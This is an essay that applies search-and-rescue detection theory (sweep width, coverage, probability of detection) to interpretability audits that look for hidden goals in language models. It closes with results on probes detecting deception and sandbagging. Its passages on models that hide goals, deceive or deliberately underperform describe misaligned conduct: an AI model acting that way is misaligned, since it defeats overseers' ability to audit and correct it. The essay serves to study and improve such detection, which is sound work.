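# Detection distance and coverage for interpretability methods inside a neural network

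## What passing distance does in search theory

Interpretability research studies the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, and what those numbers represent. One of its uses is auditing, in which an auditor searches inside a finished AI model for a target, such as a goal its developers never intended, that ordinary conversation with the model does not reveal. Some audits find a target. When an audit finds nothing, someone has to judge how strong the evidence is that the model has no such target, because the search may have missed it.

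To tell these cases apart the auditor needs the probability of detection: the chance that the completed search finds the target if the target is there. Write P for that chance, and q for the auditor's estimate, before the search, that the target exists. Bayes' theorem then gives the estimate after an empty search:

q(1 − P) / (1 − qP)

If q is 50%, an empty search lowers the estimate to about 9% when P is 90%, but only to about 47% when P is 10%.

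The evidential weight of an empty search therefore depends on P, and a feeling of having been thorough is a poor basis for estimating P. Robe and Frost (2002), in *A Method for Determining Effective Sweep Widths for Land Searches*, found the same problem in searches for lost hikers. Teams estimated P by asking searchers, or the managers who sent them out, how likely they would have been to find the missing person. Robe and Frost judged such estimates unreliable at best and proposed a calculation based on a distance.

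### Lateral range

The calculation goes back to B. O. Koopman, who worked in the U.S. Navy's Operations Evaluation Group during the Second World War, when it was hunting German submarines in the Atlantic. The group's members spent long periods in the field with naval crews, and their results had to be usable by people with no scientific training. The U.S. Coast Guard applied Koopman's theory to civil rescue in the 1950s, and maritime rescue services around the world still use it to plan searches.

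Koopman's basic variable is the lateral range, or passing distance, which is the distance between a searcher's straight track and the object at their closest approach. The U.S. Coast Guard's *A Simple Guide to Conducting Ground Search and Rescue Detection Experiments* (2006) explains that lateral range is used instead of the distance at which the searcher spots the object because a miss has no such distance. A searcher who walks past a glove without seeing it has failed to see it at every distance down to the closest approach. Every pass has a lateral range, so hits and misses can be placed on one scale by recording that range and whether the searcher saw the object.

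The lateral range curve, p(x), is the probability of detecting an object on one pass as a function of its lateral range x. Koopman derived one such curve from the geometry of an aircraft flying over the sea. His curve falls on both sides of the track, mostly because a more distant object fills a smaller angle in the observer's view. On any one pass, the searcher may also look away just as a gap opens in the bushes, or the wind may move the grass. The curve includes effects like these because p(x) is an average over many passes at the same distance.

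### Sweep width

A whole curve is awkward to plan with, so search theorists reduce it to one number. Sweep width is the area under the lateral range curve:

W = ∫ p(x) dx

The integral runs over both sides of the track. Since p(x) has no unit and x is a length, W is a length too.

The U.S. Coast Guard's guide explains sweep width, W, with two imaginary teams. One team finds everything within 10 metres of its track on either side and nothing beyond, so its sweep width is 20 metres. The other finds only half of the objects within 20 metres on either side and nothing beyond. Its sweep width is also 20 metres because, if objects are scattered evenly, half of those in a 40-metre strip is as many as all of those in a 20-metre strip. Both teams therefore find the same number of objects per kilometre. Equivalently, W is the width of the strip for which the number of objects missed inside equals the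 number found outside.

Sweep width (W) is easy to confuse with maximum range, the greatest distance at which a searcher has ever seen the object. W cannot exceed twice the maximum range and is usually well below that limit, but it cannot be calculated from the maximum range. A small bright object may occasionally be visible from very far away and still be harder to find, on average, than a large dull one. Until the late 1970s, the Coast Guard's data on how easily crews could spot life rafts and similar objects consisted mainly of maximum ranges, so its sweep widths and probabilities of detection were too high. In 1978 it began more than twenty years of experiments to replace them.

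### Coverage and the probability of detection

Suppose searchers walk a total track length L inside an area A. They have effectively swept an area W·L, and coverage is the ratio of that to the area searched:

C = W·L / A

The probability of detection at a given coverage depends on how the search tracks are arranged. Even at a coverage of 1, searchers may not have looked at every square metre, and the probability of detection may be well below 100%.

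The best case is a perfect sweep, in which the searcher finds everything within W/2 of the track and no two strips overlap. The probability of detection is then min(1, C), so it rises in a straight line with effort and reaches certainty at C = 1. The usual assumption for real searches is much less flattering. Koopman's law for random search is

P = 1 − e^(−C)

Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, gives the derivation. It assumes the target is equally likely to be anywhere in A and divides the searcher's path into n short pieces. Each piece sweeps an area W·L/n, so it finds the target with probability W·L/(nA), which is C/n. If the pieces are placed independently, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − C/n)^n, which approaches e^(−C) as n grows. The search does worse than the perfect sweep because some pieces cross ground already searched.

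Shubert then shows a gap in the argument. Koopman assumed independence only for pieces of track that are "not too near" each other, but the limit requires arbitrarily short pieces, and a searcher whose position at one instant is independent of the position an instant before would have to jump about. Shubert instead used a continuous random walk, for a search along a line, and found that the chance of detection at first grows with the square root of time, rather than in proportion to time as in Koopman's law. The exponential law is therefore an idealisation, and Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003), in *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, explain why planners use it anyway. It fits a wide range of real conditions, in which searchers swerve round obstacles and go back to look at things twice. It also lets planners add coverages, because two searches with coverages C₁ and C₂ both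 miss with probability e^(−C₁) × e^(−C₂), the same as one search with coverage C₁ + C₂.

In a worked example, a searcher detects an object with probability 0.8 if it lies within 50 metres of the track on either side, 0.3 if it lies between 50 and 100 metres away, and 0 beyond that. The inner strip is 100 metres wide and contributes 0.8 × 100 = 80 metres to the sweep width W. The two outer strips together are also 100 metres wide and contribute 0.3 × 100 = 30 metres, so W = 110 metres. Over 20 kilometres of track, the searcher effectively sweeps 0.11 × 20 = 2.2 square kilometres. In an area of 4 square kilometres, the coverage is C = 2.2 / 4 = 0.55. Random search then finds the object with probability P = 1 − e^(−0.55), or 42%, while a perfect sweep finds it with probability 55%.

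Evenly spaced parallel tracks would do equally well here. Twenty kilometres of track in 4 square kilometres puts the lines 200 metres apart, so the strips of detection touch without overlapping. But if the effort doubles, the lines are 100 metres apart. Every point is then within 50 metres of one line and within 100 metres of another, and the chance that both passes miss is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 if the passes are independent.

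| Track length in 4 km² | Coverage | Random search | Parallel tracks, this searcher | Perfect sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.275 | 24% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 20 km | 0.55 | 42% | 55% | 55% |
| 40 km | 1.10 | 67% | 86% | 100% |

Coverage doubles from each row to the next. Under random search, the probability of detection less than doubles at each step, and with parallel tracks it doubles only until the strips overlap. From that point on, this searcher can't reach the probabilities in the last column, because a coverage of 1 guarantees detection only if the sensor never misses inside its strip.

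If a searcher initially puts the chance that the object is in the area at 50%, a random search at C = 0.55 that finds nothing lowers it to 37%, and a perfect sweep that finds nothing lowers it to 31%. Neither is low enough to justify ending the search. Both figures apply only to these 4 square kilometres. The chance that a search succeeds is the chance that the object is in the area multiplied by P, so a planner choosing among several areas keeps separate figures for each.

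### How searchers measure the curve

Using any of this requires a measured value of W, which has to come from an experiment with objects at known locations because no instrument gives it directly.

Robe and Frost ran a detection experiment on 15 June 2002 in a state park near Logan, West Virginia. They placed twelve fluorescent orange gloves and nine black rubbish bags at random positions along 2.25 kilometres of woodland trail. They filled the bags with balloons to make them about the size of a person. Thirty-two volunteers walked the trail, each followed closely by a recorder who noted every reported sighting. Robe and Frost recommend that recorders keep a neutral expression and that searchers not learn how many objects there are until everyone has finished. Each searcher passed every object, so there were 384 chances to see a glove and 288 to see a bag.

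The searchers saw a glove 179 times and missed one 205 times. To get the sweep width, W, from such data, Robe and Frost looked for the distance at which the number of finds farther out equals the number of misses closer in. That distance is half of W. For the glove it was 18 metres, so W was 36 metres. For the bag, W was 58 metres.

The raw curve for the glove is much rougher than the theory suggests. All 32 searchers saw the glove at 9 metres, but only 23 saw the one at 2 metres. Searchers saw the two gloves at 32 metres twice in 64 passes. Yet 25 of the 32 saw the farthest glove, at 41 metres, which lay on an open, sunlit slope across a ravine. Robe and Frost had placed it 28 metres from a stretch of trail where it was hidden from view, and had not noticed that it was clearly visible from another stretch. When they counted that glove as missed by everyone, W fell only from 36 to 33 metres.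 So distance predicts detection on average but can be a poor predictor for a single object, while the sum over distances is fairly stable.

Robe and Frost allow recorders to note sightings of things that were not test objects, but the analysis discards these false alarms, so W is no lower for a searcher who reports every tree stump. This does little harm when a rescuer can walk over and check. But if users can raise an instrument's sensitivity at will, its detection rate means very little without a false alarm rate.

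Records of misses matter even more. Richardson (1968), in *Empirical Sweep Width Analysis (Air to Surface)*, tried to estimate sweep widths for the Coast Guard from 3,861 reports of vessels that observers had sighted from aircraft. The reports gave the range, bearing, altitude and weather for the sightings, but contained nothing about the vessels that the observers had flown past without seeing. Richardson could not infer how many vessels had been available to be seen, so he had to assume that there were no more at any distance than the largest number sighted at a single distance. This gave him only an upper bound on W. Anyone who knows an interpretability method only from its published successes similarly lacks a record of its misses.

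Full experiments are laborious, so planners would like a shortcut. Chiacchia, Frost and colleagues (2014), in *Use of the Visual Range of Detection to Estimate Effective Sweep Width*, pooled ten North American experiments and found a robust correlation between W and detection range, which a team can measure quickly on the spot. Because the correlation is empirical, it has to be tested in each new environment. But it shows that a quick measurement can sometimes replace a laborious one, once enough full experiments have been done to establish how the two are related.

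### A sweep width has three owners

A sensor has a separate sweep width, W, for each combination of search object and conditions, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's guide. The West Virginia volunteers had one sweep width for gloves and another for bags, on the same trail on the same day. Richardson estimates that a 40-knot wind cuts the sweep width for small boats to about a fifth of its average value, and for ships to about half. The effect of wind on an aircraft observer's sweep width therefore depends on the search object.

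Some ways of searching have no sweep width. The guide says that it would be difficult or inappropriate to apply the theory to man-trackers, investigators and tracking dogs, who mainly find and collect information. Air-scent dogs are a borderline case. An experiment might work for them, but the experimenters would first have to decide what counts as an opportunity to detect and how to calculate lateral range, presumably because scent does not travel in straight lines. This is a useful precedent because it shows that, even within search theory, a new kind of sensor can require a new definition of distance before anyone can draw a curve.

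### The parts of a transformer

To apply the same arithmetic to an interpretability instrument, treated as a sensor, we would need a quantity inside the network to replace x, the passing distance. That quantity would have to meet conditions we take for granted when we measure distance in metres. The candidates all refer to parts of a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token as a long list of numbers (a vector), and revises these vectors step by step until it can predict the next token.

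The revisions happen one layer at a time, and a large model has dozens of layers. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately.

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each token position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then brings in a mixture of their information according to those weights. Different heads can pick up different things. For example, one might link a pronoun to a name, while another copies an earlier word.

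The **residual stream** is the running sum of vectors that each layer reads from and adds to. Roughly, the vector after a layer equals the vector before it, plus what the attention heads and the feed-forward part add. Because layers add to the sum rather than overwriting it, information from one layer can remain readable many layers later. A concept in a network therefore need not have one location, unlike a glove.

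**Activations** are the numbers that the network computes while processing a particular input, whereas the weights are set in training and stay the same for every input. Most instruments read activations, at sites such as the residual stream after a given layer, the output of one attention head, or one token position. If none of the examined inputs triggers a hidden goal, the activations may hold no trace of it.

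### Probe, sparse autoencoder, circuit analysis

A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict a labelled property, such as whether a statement is true. The most common kind, a linear probe, takes the activation vector h at one site, computes a score w·h + b, and predicts that the property is present if the score passes a threshold. Training sets the direction w and the offset b from labelled examples, so the auditor must already know what to look for and have examples of it. A probe finds nothing when it does no better than guessing on examples it wasn't trained on.

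**Sparse autoencoder.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of learned features. It turns h into a list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds h as a sum in which each strength multiplies that feature's own direction. Training penalises two things, the error of the rebuilt vector and the total strength of the active features:

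loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here ĥ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets how strongly training favours short lists. Dictionaries have from thousands to millions of features. Some never activate on any data, and the rest are called alive. The auditor does not have to name the target in advance, but does have to work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. An SAE search can therefore fail because the dictionary has no feature for the target, or because it has one whose meaning the auditor does not recognise. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) makes the same distinction between detection and recognition, using the example of an ice patrol radar that detects ships as readily as icebergs, so that the operators have to tell them apart.

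**Circuit analysis.** A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. To find one, the researcher starts with the behaviour, then switches off a component, such as an attention head, or replaces its activations with those from a different input, and measures how much the output changes. Components that make a large difference go into the circuit. Probes and SAEs read the network without disturbing it, whereas circuit analysis intervenes on it. The method also needs the behaviour to appear at least once, so an auditor can't start until they have seen the model act on its hidden goal.

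## What a substitute for distance must satisfy

Physical distance doesn't apply inside a neural network, so a detection curve for a probe or a sparse autoencoder must plot detection against some other variable. Almost any measurable variable will give a curve, but search theorists also need to turn the curve into a coverage figure and a probability of detection. To do so, they rely on five properties of distance, each of which can be used to test a substitute.

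- **Steady fall.** On average, detection becomes less likely as distance grows.
- **Choice of track.** The searcher sets the distance by deciding where to walk, and can pass closer to a suspicious thicket without knowing whether anything is in it.
- **Known spread.** The searcher doesn't know how far the object is from the track, but does know how such distances are distributed. If the object is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, every distance from a randomly placed track is equally likely.
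- **Addition.** Sweep widths from separate tracks combine into one coverage figure.
- **Other properties fixed.** Only distance varies along the curve, while the object and the conditions stay the same.

The last property matters a lot in practice. Koester, Cooper and colleagues (2004), in *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue*, ran five experiments across the United States with human-sized dummies. The sweep width was 142 metres for a brightly coloured dummy in a Virginia forest in winter, and 17 metres for a drab one in dense forest in Washington State. Sweep width can also be estimated by multiplying the detection range by a factor, but that factor depends on the object too. Chiacchia and colleagues recommend 1.8 for highly visible objects and 1.1 for those that are hard to see.

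A variable can fail some of these tests and still be useful. If it fails the addition test, an auditor can still state a detection rate for a single reading. But if its spread is unknown, the curve alone does not give a probability of detection.

### Why the known spread matters most

The derivation of sweep width in the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* assumes that objects are equally common at every distance from the searcher's track. Suppose objects lie evenly over the sea, N to each square kilometre, and an aircraft flies at speed v. In a strip between distances x₁ and x₂ from its track, it passes N·v·(x₂ − x₁) objects per hour and detects a fraction of them equal to the average of p(x) over the strip. Adding up the strips gives N·v·∫p(x)dx, or N·v·W, detections per hour. N can come outside the integral only because it is the same at every distance. If the objects cluster near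 the track, the area under the curve no longer predicts how many the aircraft will find.

Forrest (1975), in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, gives the general formula for the probability of detection on one pass:

P = ∫ p(x) π(x) dx

Here π(x) is the probability density of the target's lateral range. If that range is equally likely to be anything from −R to R, the density is 1/(2R) and P is W/(2R). For any other distribution, the searcher needs to know both π and p to calculate P.

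On land, the layout of the search can supply π. *Improving Estimates of Bird Density Using Multiple-Covariate Distance Sampling* (Marques, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) describes how ecologists use this to count birds. Observers walk along randomly placed lines or stand at randomly placed points, and record the distance to each bird they detect. Around random lines, the true number of birds is on average the same at every distance. Around random points, it grows in proportion to distance, because a ring farther out covers more ground. Suppose detection falls in a straight line from certainty at zero distance to nothing at 100 metres. The average chance of detecting a bird within 100 metres is then one half from a line and one third from a point. The observer can work out both figures without knowing the birds' habits, because the random placement determines how the birds' distances are distributed.

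Nobody places hidden goals in a network at random, so an auditor has to make an assumption about how often a target is likely to be active. Suppose an instrument finds every target that is active on more than 1% of inputs and misses every rarer one, and the auditor believes only that the target is active on between 0.1% and 10% of inputs. The auditor might treat every percentage in that range as equally likely, or every order of magnitude, or every average number of inputs per activation, from 10 to 1,000. The last column of the table shows how far a search that finds nothing would lower an initial estimate of 50% that the target exists.

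| What the auditor treats as evenly spread | Probability of detection | Estimate after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 91% | 8% |
| Logarithm of the share | 50% | 33% |
| Inputs per activation | 9% | 48% |

The instrument has the same detection curve in every row. The choice of scale can reverse a comparison between instruments. A second instrument that finds 70% of targets at any share would be worse than this one if shares are evenly spread, and better under either of the other assumptions. Searchers on land avoid the problem because they agree to measure ground in square metres, and an even spread over the ground is often a reasonable starting assumption. There is no similar agreement on how to measure the frequency or strength of a concept, so the area under the curve has no fixed meaning, and the auditor has to defend a particular π.

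Search theorists sometimes assume a distribution for something they can't observe. *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width* analyses a search in which the sensor's sweep width is fixed but unknown. Most of its results assume that the width follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. A search that finds nothing then changes the estimates of both the sweep width and the target's location.

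The same reasoning shows why addition can fail inside a network. Suppose half of all possible targets are strong, so that one reading finds them 90% of the time, and half are weak, so that one reading finds them 10% of the time. A single reading then has a 50% chance of success. If it finds nothing and a target is nevertheless there, the target is weak with probability 90%, and a second reading has only an 18% chance of finding it. According to Forrest, the chance of success over n looks is

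1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)…(1 − gₙ)

where each g is the chance that a look succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. Here that is 1 − 0.5 × 0.82, or 59%, whereas two independent readings would reach 75%. A hiker who walks a new track passes the glove at a new distance. An auditor who repeats a reading faces a target that is just as weak as before. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook on finding flaws in engines, airframes and vehicles, lists the idea that repeated inspections improve detection as a common misconception.

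### Three kinds of variable

The substitutes for distance proposed for neural networks describe different things. A layer or component describes where the instrument reads, and the frequency or strength of a concept describes the target. The angle between a probe's direction and the target's direction describes a relation between the instrument and the target, as does the mismatch between the probe's training examples and the target.

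| What the variable describes | Examples | Counterpart on land | Can the auditor set it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the instrument reads | Layer, component, token position | Where the searcher walks | Yes |
| What the target is like | Signal strength, frequency, causal effect, behavioural strength | Size and colour of the object | No |
| Relation between instrument and target | Angle, mismatch in training data | Distance | In part, by changing the instrument |

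Distance is a relation between two positions, and a layer number gives only one of them, the layer the auditor is examining. To measure a distance, the auditor would also have to know the target's position, and a concept carried along the residual stream may not have a single position.

Properties of the target correspond to the size of the search object, not its distance. In Koopman's model of an aircraft looking for ships, the chance of spotting a ship's wake in a single glimpse is approximately kh/r³, where r is the range, h is the aircraft's altitude, and k combines the area of the wake with its contrast and the viewing conditions. The resulting sweep width is 2√(2πkh/v), where v is the relative speed, so a wake with four times the area has twice the sweep width. Changing the wake changes the whole lateral range curve, whereas changing the distance moves the observer along the same curve.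 Plotting detection against the strength of a concept is useful for showing how detectability varies between objects, but it does not show how close the instrument came.

"Signal strength" can mean how strongly the network represents the target or how strongly the instrument responds to it. Flaw inspectors make a similar distinction, writing a for the size of a flaw and â for the response it produces. The response depends on both the object and its relation to the sensor. For example, a nearby glove can fill the same angle in a searcher's view as a distant person. The response also can't serve as the horizontal axis of a detection curve, because if detection means that the response exceeds a threshold, the curve is a step at that threshold by definition, however good or bad the instrument is. The auditor therefore has to measure the variable on that axis separately from the response that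 decides the verdict.

### Flaws and birds

Non-destructive testing, the inspection of parts without damaging them, has detection functions that do not use distance at all. Engineers write POD(a) for the fraction of flaws of size a that an inspection should find, given that they exist. They estimate it by inspecting specimens with flaws of known size. Some methods report only a hit or a miss. Where the instrument gives a numerical response, the engineers fit a line, â = β₀ + β₁a + ε, in which ε is random error with standard deviation τ. The inspector reports a flaw when â exceeds a decision threshold t. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this gives

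POD(a) = Φ((β₀ + β₁a − t) / τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Detection reaches 50% at the size where the line crosses the threshold.

Flaw size fails the tests of choice and known spread, because the inspector can't set it and nobody knows in advance how many flaws of each size a part contains. Engineers avoid this problem by reporting the size at which detection reaches 90%, written a₉₀, instead of averaging over sizes. They then compare a₉₀ with the size of crack the part can tolerate. According to the Department of Defense, a reliability test is meant to find the largest crack the system can miss, not the smallest it can find. An auditor could similarly report the weakest target that an instrument finds 90% of the time. But that figure would be reassuring only if hidden goals below some level of strength were harmless, and a goal that is active on very few inputs may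 do serious damage on those few.

The handbook also requires a definition of flaw size under which flaws of similar size produce similar responses, a condition that would be hard to meet for concepts. It warns that this is especially important for shapeless targets such as corrosion. In one of its examples, a curve combining data from four engine disks puts the size for 90% detection, with 95% confidence, at 132 thousandths of an inch (3.4 millimetres), but the curve does not represent any of the four disks. Detection rates pooled from several language models could likewise fail to represent any one of them.

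In the 1980s the consensus was to space the sizes of test flaws evenly on a logarithmic scale. The handbook now recommends a linear scale, which gives a more precise estimate of a₉₀. This choice affects how precisely engineers know the curve, but not what the curve means. The mix of test cases matters more when a researcher plants hidden goals of varying difficulty in test models and reports the fraction that a method finds, because that fraction is an average over the planted goals and depends directly on how many were easy.

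The method that Marques and colleagues describe for counting birds keeps distance and adds other variables to it. Its detection function g(y, z) gives the probability of detecting a bird at distance y when other properties have the values z, such as habitat, observer or flock size. In one common form,

g(y, z) = exp(−y² / 2σ²), with σ = exp(β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …)

The properties in z stretch or shrink the curve without changing its general shape. If σ is 50 metres for birds in dense forest and 100 metres for birds in open country, an observer detects 14% of the forest birds at 100 metres and 61% of the open-country birds at the same distance. In an audit, y would be a relation such as an angle, and z would contain the target's strength and frequency.

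The standard version of this method assumes that the observer detects every bird at zero distance. The version with added variables also requires a bird's distance to be independent of its other properties, which random placement of the lines usually ensures. This independence might easily fail in an audit, for example if probes are better aligned with strongly represented concepts than with weak ones.

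Ecologists do not have to assume a distribution π for z, because they have detected some birds. For each detected bird, they calculate the chance of detecting a bird with its properties, and count it as one divided by that chance. A bird of a kind that observers detect 25% of the time therefore counts as four. An audit that finds nothing has no detected targets to count this way, so its estimate of the number of targets is zero whatever the detection function is. To say how likely the search was to miss a target, the auditor still has to average over an assumed π.

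### Why a curve needs a false positive rate

Forrest notes that search theorists often ignore false alarms. An auditor whose instrument produces a score can't ignore them, because the detection rate depends on where the auditor sets the threshold.

Suppose that readings without a target are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a target raises the mean by s without changing the variation. For a threshold t, the false positive rate is 1 − Φ(t) and the detection rate is 1 − Φ(t − s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

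| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection, s = 1 | Detection, s = 2 | Detection, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 9% | 37% | 75% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 2% | 14% | 46% |

The same instrument can detect a target with s = 2 at a rate of 76% or 14%, depending on its setting. In a thousand readings with no target, the first setting produces about a hundred false alarms and the second about one.

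False alarms also add to the area under a detection curve. Suppose a device senses nothing and sounds an alarm at random on 10% of passes. If an experimenter counts those alarms as detections, the curve is flat at 10%. Over a strip 1,000 metres wide, the area under it, which is the apparent sweep width, is 100 metres, and a wider strip would make it larger. Robe and Frost discarded such reports, but an auditor usually has only the score and has to remove the contribution of false alarms before calculating any area.

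Tests of flaw inspection therefore measure both rates. In NASA guidance for demonstrations with few specimens, the test is whether an inspector finds more than 90% of flaws of a chosen size and keeps the false positive rate below a limit, which is 1% in the examples. Measuring the false positive rate requires sites known to have no flaw, and these must resemble the parts that inspectors will later examine. The Department of Defense gives the example of specimens ground smooth that stand in for parts with lathe grooves. The false positive rate may be higher on the real parts than in the test. For an audit, the equivalent of a flawless specimen is a model known to lack the target, and a false positive rate measured on a small or lightly trained model may likewise understate the rate on the model under audit.

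## Probes: angle, signal strength and the share of active inputs

A linear probe reads activations along one direction. If the network also represents the target as a direction, the angle between the two measures how far the probe points away from the target, much as lateral range measures how far a searcher's track passes from the search object.

Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC does not depend on a threshold, which makes probes easier to compare, but a probe with a high AUC may still miss most examples with the property at a strict threshold.

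### From angle to detection

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, derive the AUC for a probe pointing in any direction. Suppose that activations with the property and activations without it form two normally distributed clouds of the same shape, whose centres differ by a vector Δ. A probe with direction w gives an activation h the score w·h, so the average scores of the two clouds differ by w·Δ. Now draw one activation from each cloud and subtract the scores. The difference is normally distributed with mean w·Δ and twice the variance of a single score, and the AUC is the chance that it is positive:

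AUC = Φ( w·Δ / √(2 wᵀΣw) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the activations in a cloud spread in each direction. If they spread equally in every direction, only two numbers matter. One is the separation s, the distance between the centres in units of that spread. The other is the angle θ between the probe and the line joining the centres. The probe picks up only the part of the separation that lies along its own direction, which is s·cos θ, so

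AUC = Φ( s·cos θ / √2 )

The table applies this to a target with s = 4. The last column uses the threshold formula for detection rates, with s·cos θ in place of s.

| Angle to the target | AUC | Detection at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.998 | 95% |
| 30° | 0.993 | 87% |
| 45° | 0.977 | 69% |
| 60° | 0.92 | 37% |
| 80° | 0.69 | 5% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 1% |

A probe that is 60° off has an AUC of 0.92, which many papers would report as a success, but at this threshold it misses nearly two thirds of the active inputs. At 90° the detection rate equals the false positive rate, so the probe carries no information.

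Separation (s) and angle enter the formula only as a product. An AUC of 0.92 could therefore come from a target with s = 4 and a probe 60° off, or one with s = 2 and a perfectly aimed probe. An auditor who plots detection against angle has to state s, just as a rescue planner has to state whether a sweep width is for gloves or for bags.

### Angle as a distance

Angle meets most of the criteria for a substitute for distance. Detection falls steadily as the angle between the probe and the target grows from 0° to 90°. The auditor chooses the probe's direction and can turn it without changing the target's strength.

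The angle between a random probe direction and any fixed direction has a known distribution, which is concentrated near 90° in high dimensions. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine of this angle has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. Activations in many mid-sized language models have 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64. The chance that the cosine exceeds c in absolute value is at most 2e^(−dc²/2), so fewer than 3 random directions in a billion have a cosine beyond ±0.1, and a cosine of 0.1 is still an angle of about 84°.

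At a 1% false positive rate, a probe pointed in a random direction detects a target with s = 4 with an average probability of 1.01%. This is barely better than raising alarms at random, which would detect the target 1% of the time.

The effective number of dimensions may be much smaller. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that most of the variation in their data lies along a few directions. They put the effective number below 100, in a model whose activations have 8,192 dimensions. If activations varied equally in 100 dimensions and not at all in the others, about a third of random directions within those 100 would have a cosine above 0.1 in absolute value with a given direction, but only about one in 10 million would have a cosine above 0.5 (an angle of 60°).

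Labelled examples do the finding instead. The simplest trained probe points from the average activation without the property to the average activation with it. With n labelled examples, half of each kind, sampling error shifts that direction by a random vector whose squared length is about 4d/n in units of the spread. The probe's cosine is then roughly s/√(s² + 4d/n). For d = 4,096 this gives:

| Labelled examples | Angle, s = 2 | AUC, s = 2 | Angle, s = 4 | AUC, s = 4 |
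|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81° | 0.59 | 73° | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 64° | 0.73 | 45° | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 33° | 0.88 | 18° | 1.00 |

Labels bring the probe closer to its target, especially when the target is strong. Distance therefore depends on the target's strength, whereas bird surveyors rely on distance being independent of other properties.

If an auditor reads several directions at right angles to one another, the squares of their cosines add. A random set of 1,024 such directions out of 4,096 captures, on average, a quarter of the squared separation, so the best single score built from all of them performs like one probe at 60°. But to build that score, the auditor has to know how much weight to give each direction, which again requires labelled examples of the target.

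### Which angle to measure

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the ordinary angle between two probes does not account for this. Two probes may differ greatly in directions where the data hardly vary and still give every input nearly the same score.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, correct for this with a cosine that gives each direction more weight the more the data vary along it:

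cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / ( √(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv) )

If Σ is the average covariance within the two classes and v is the best possible probe, this weighted cosine, cos_Σ, equals the probe's separation divided by the largest separation any probe can reach. The angle formula then also holds for unequal spread, with cos_Σ in place of cos θ and the largest separation in place of s.

In their tests they used a close variant of this cosine, weighted by the covariance of all the data together. They trained probes on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, using three language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and tested probes from one dataset on others. In every condition, a linear fit on the weighted cosine between a probe and one trained on the test dataset explained at least 93% of the variation in the first probe's AUC. With the ordinary cosine, the figure fell as low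 as 6%. This is good evidence that angle, when measured with the weighted cosine, governs how well a probe transfers.

The largest separation was above 20 in every one of these tasks. At s = 20, a probe with a weighted angle of 84° still has an AUC of 0.92, so almost all of the drop in detection happens in the last few degrees before 90°. Separations this large call for caution because they can come from directions in which activations barely vary, and because standard estimates of s tend to be too high when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Hai and Li describe a case with 300 examples, 768 dimensions and no difference between the classes, where the standard estimate was 3.24. Their method, which estimates the difference twice on separate halves of the data, gave 0.50.

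A more serious limitation for auditing is that the calculation uses labelled data from the dataset on which the probe will be tested. An auditor can therefore use it to explain why a probe failed on a known target, but not to measure the angle between a probe and a target that nobody has found.

Measuring an angle also assumes that the target is a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where it is not. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers used in addition along a spiral. A concept laid out in a circle has no single angle to measure. Curvature also limits a linear probe at its best angle, because the probe measures the straight-line distance between two points on the circle, which can't exceed the diameter however far apart the points are along the arc. In simulations with noise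 in every direction, flexible, nonlinear probes recovered essentially none of this loss, although Hai and Li had expected them to recover some.

Whether a concept looks like a direction can also depend on how the researcher labels it. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes told black pieces from white ones with 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the labels were "my piece" and "your piece". An auditor who had tried only the first labels might have concluded that the network did not keep track of the board.

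### Probes on unfamiliar data

Nobody has labelled examples of an unknown hidden goal, so an auditor has to train the probe on something similar, such as lies the model told in a role-play, and hope the probe transfers to the hidden goal. Research from 2026 shows that transfer varies widely even among known kinds of deception.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe's AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets, Confirm and Report, and 0.606 on a dataset about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the model's activations contained the information, but the role-play probe used the wrong direction.

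The angle formula gives a rough estimate of how far the role-play probe was from the best direction. If the probes trained on the test data pointed in about the best direction, the role-play probe was about 76° off for sandbagging, about 70° off for the Report dataset and somewhat over 40° off for Confirm.

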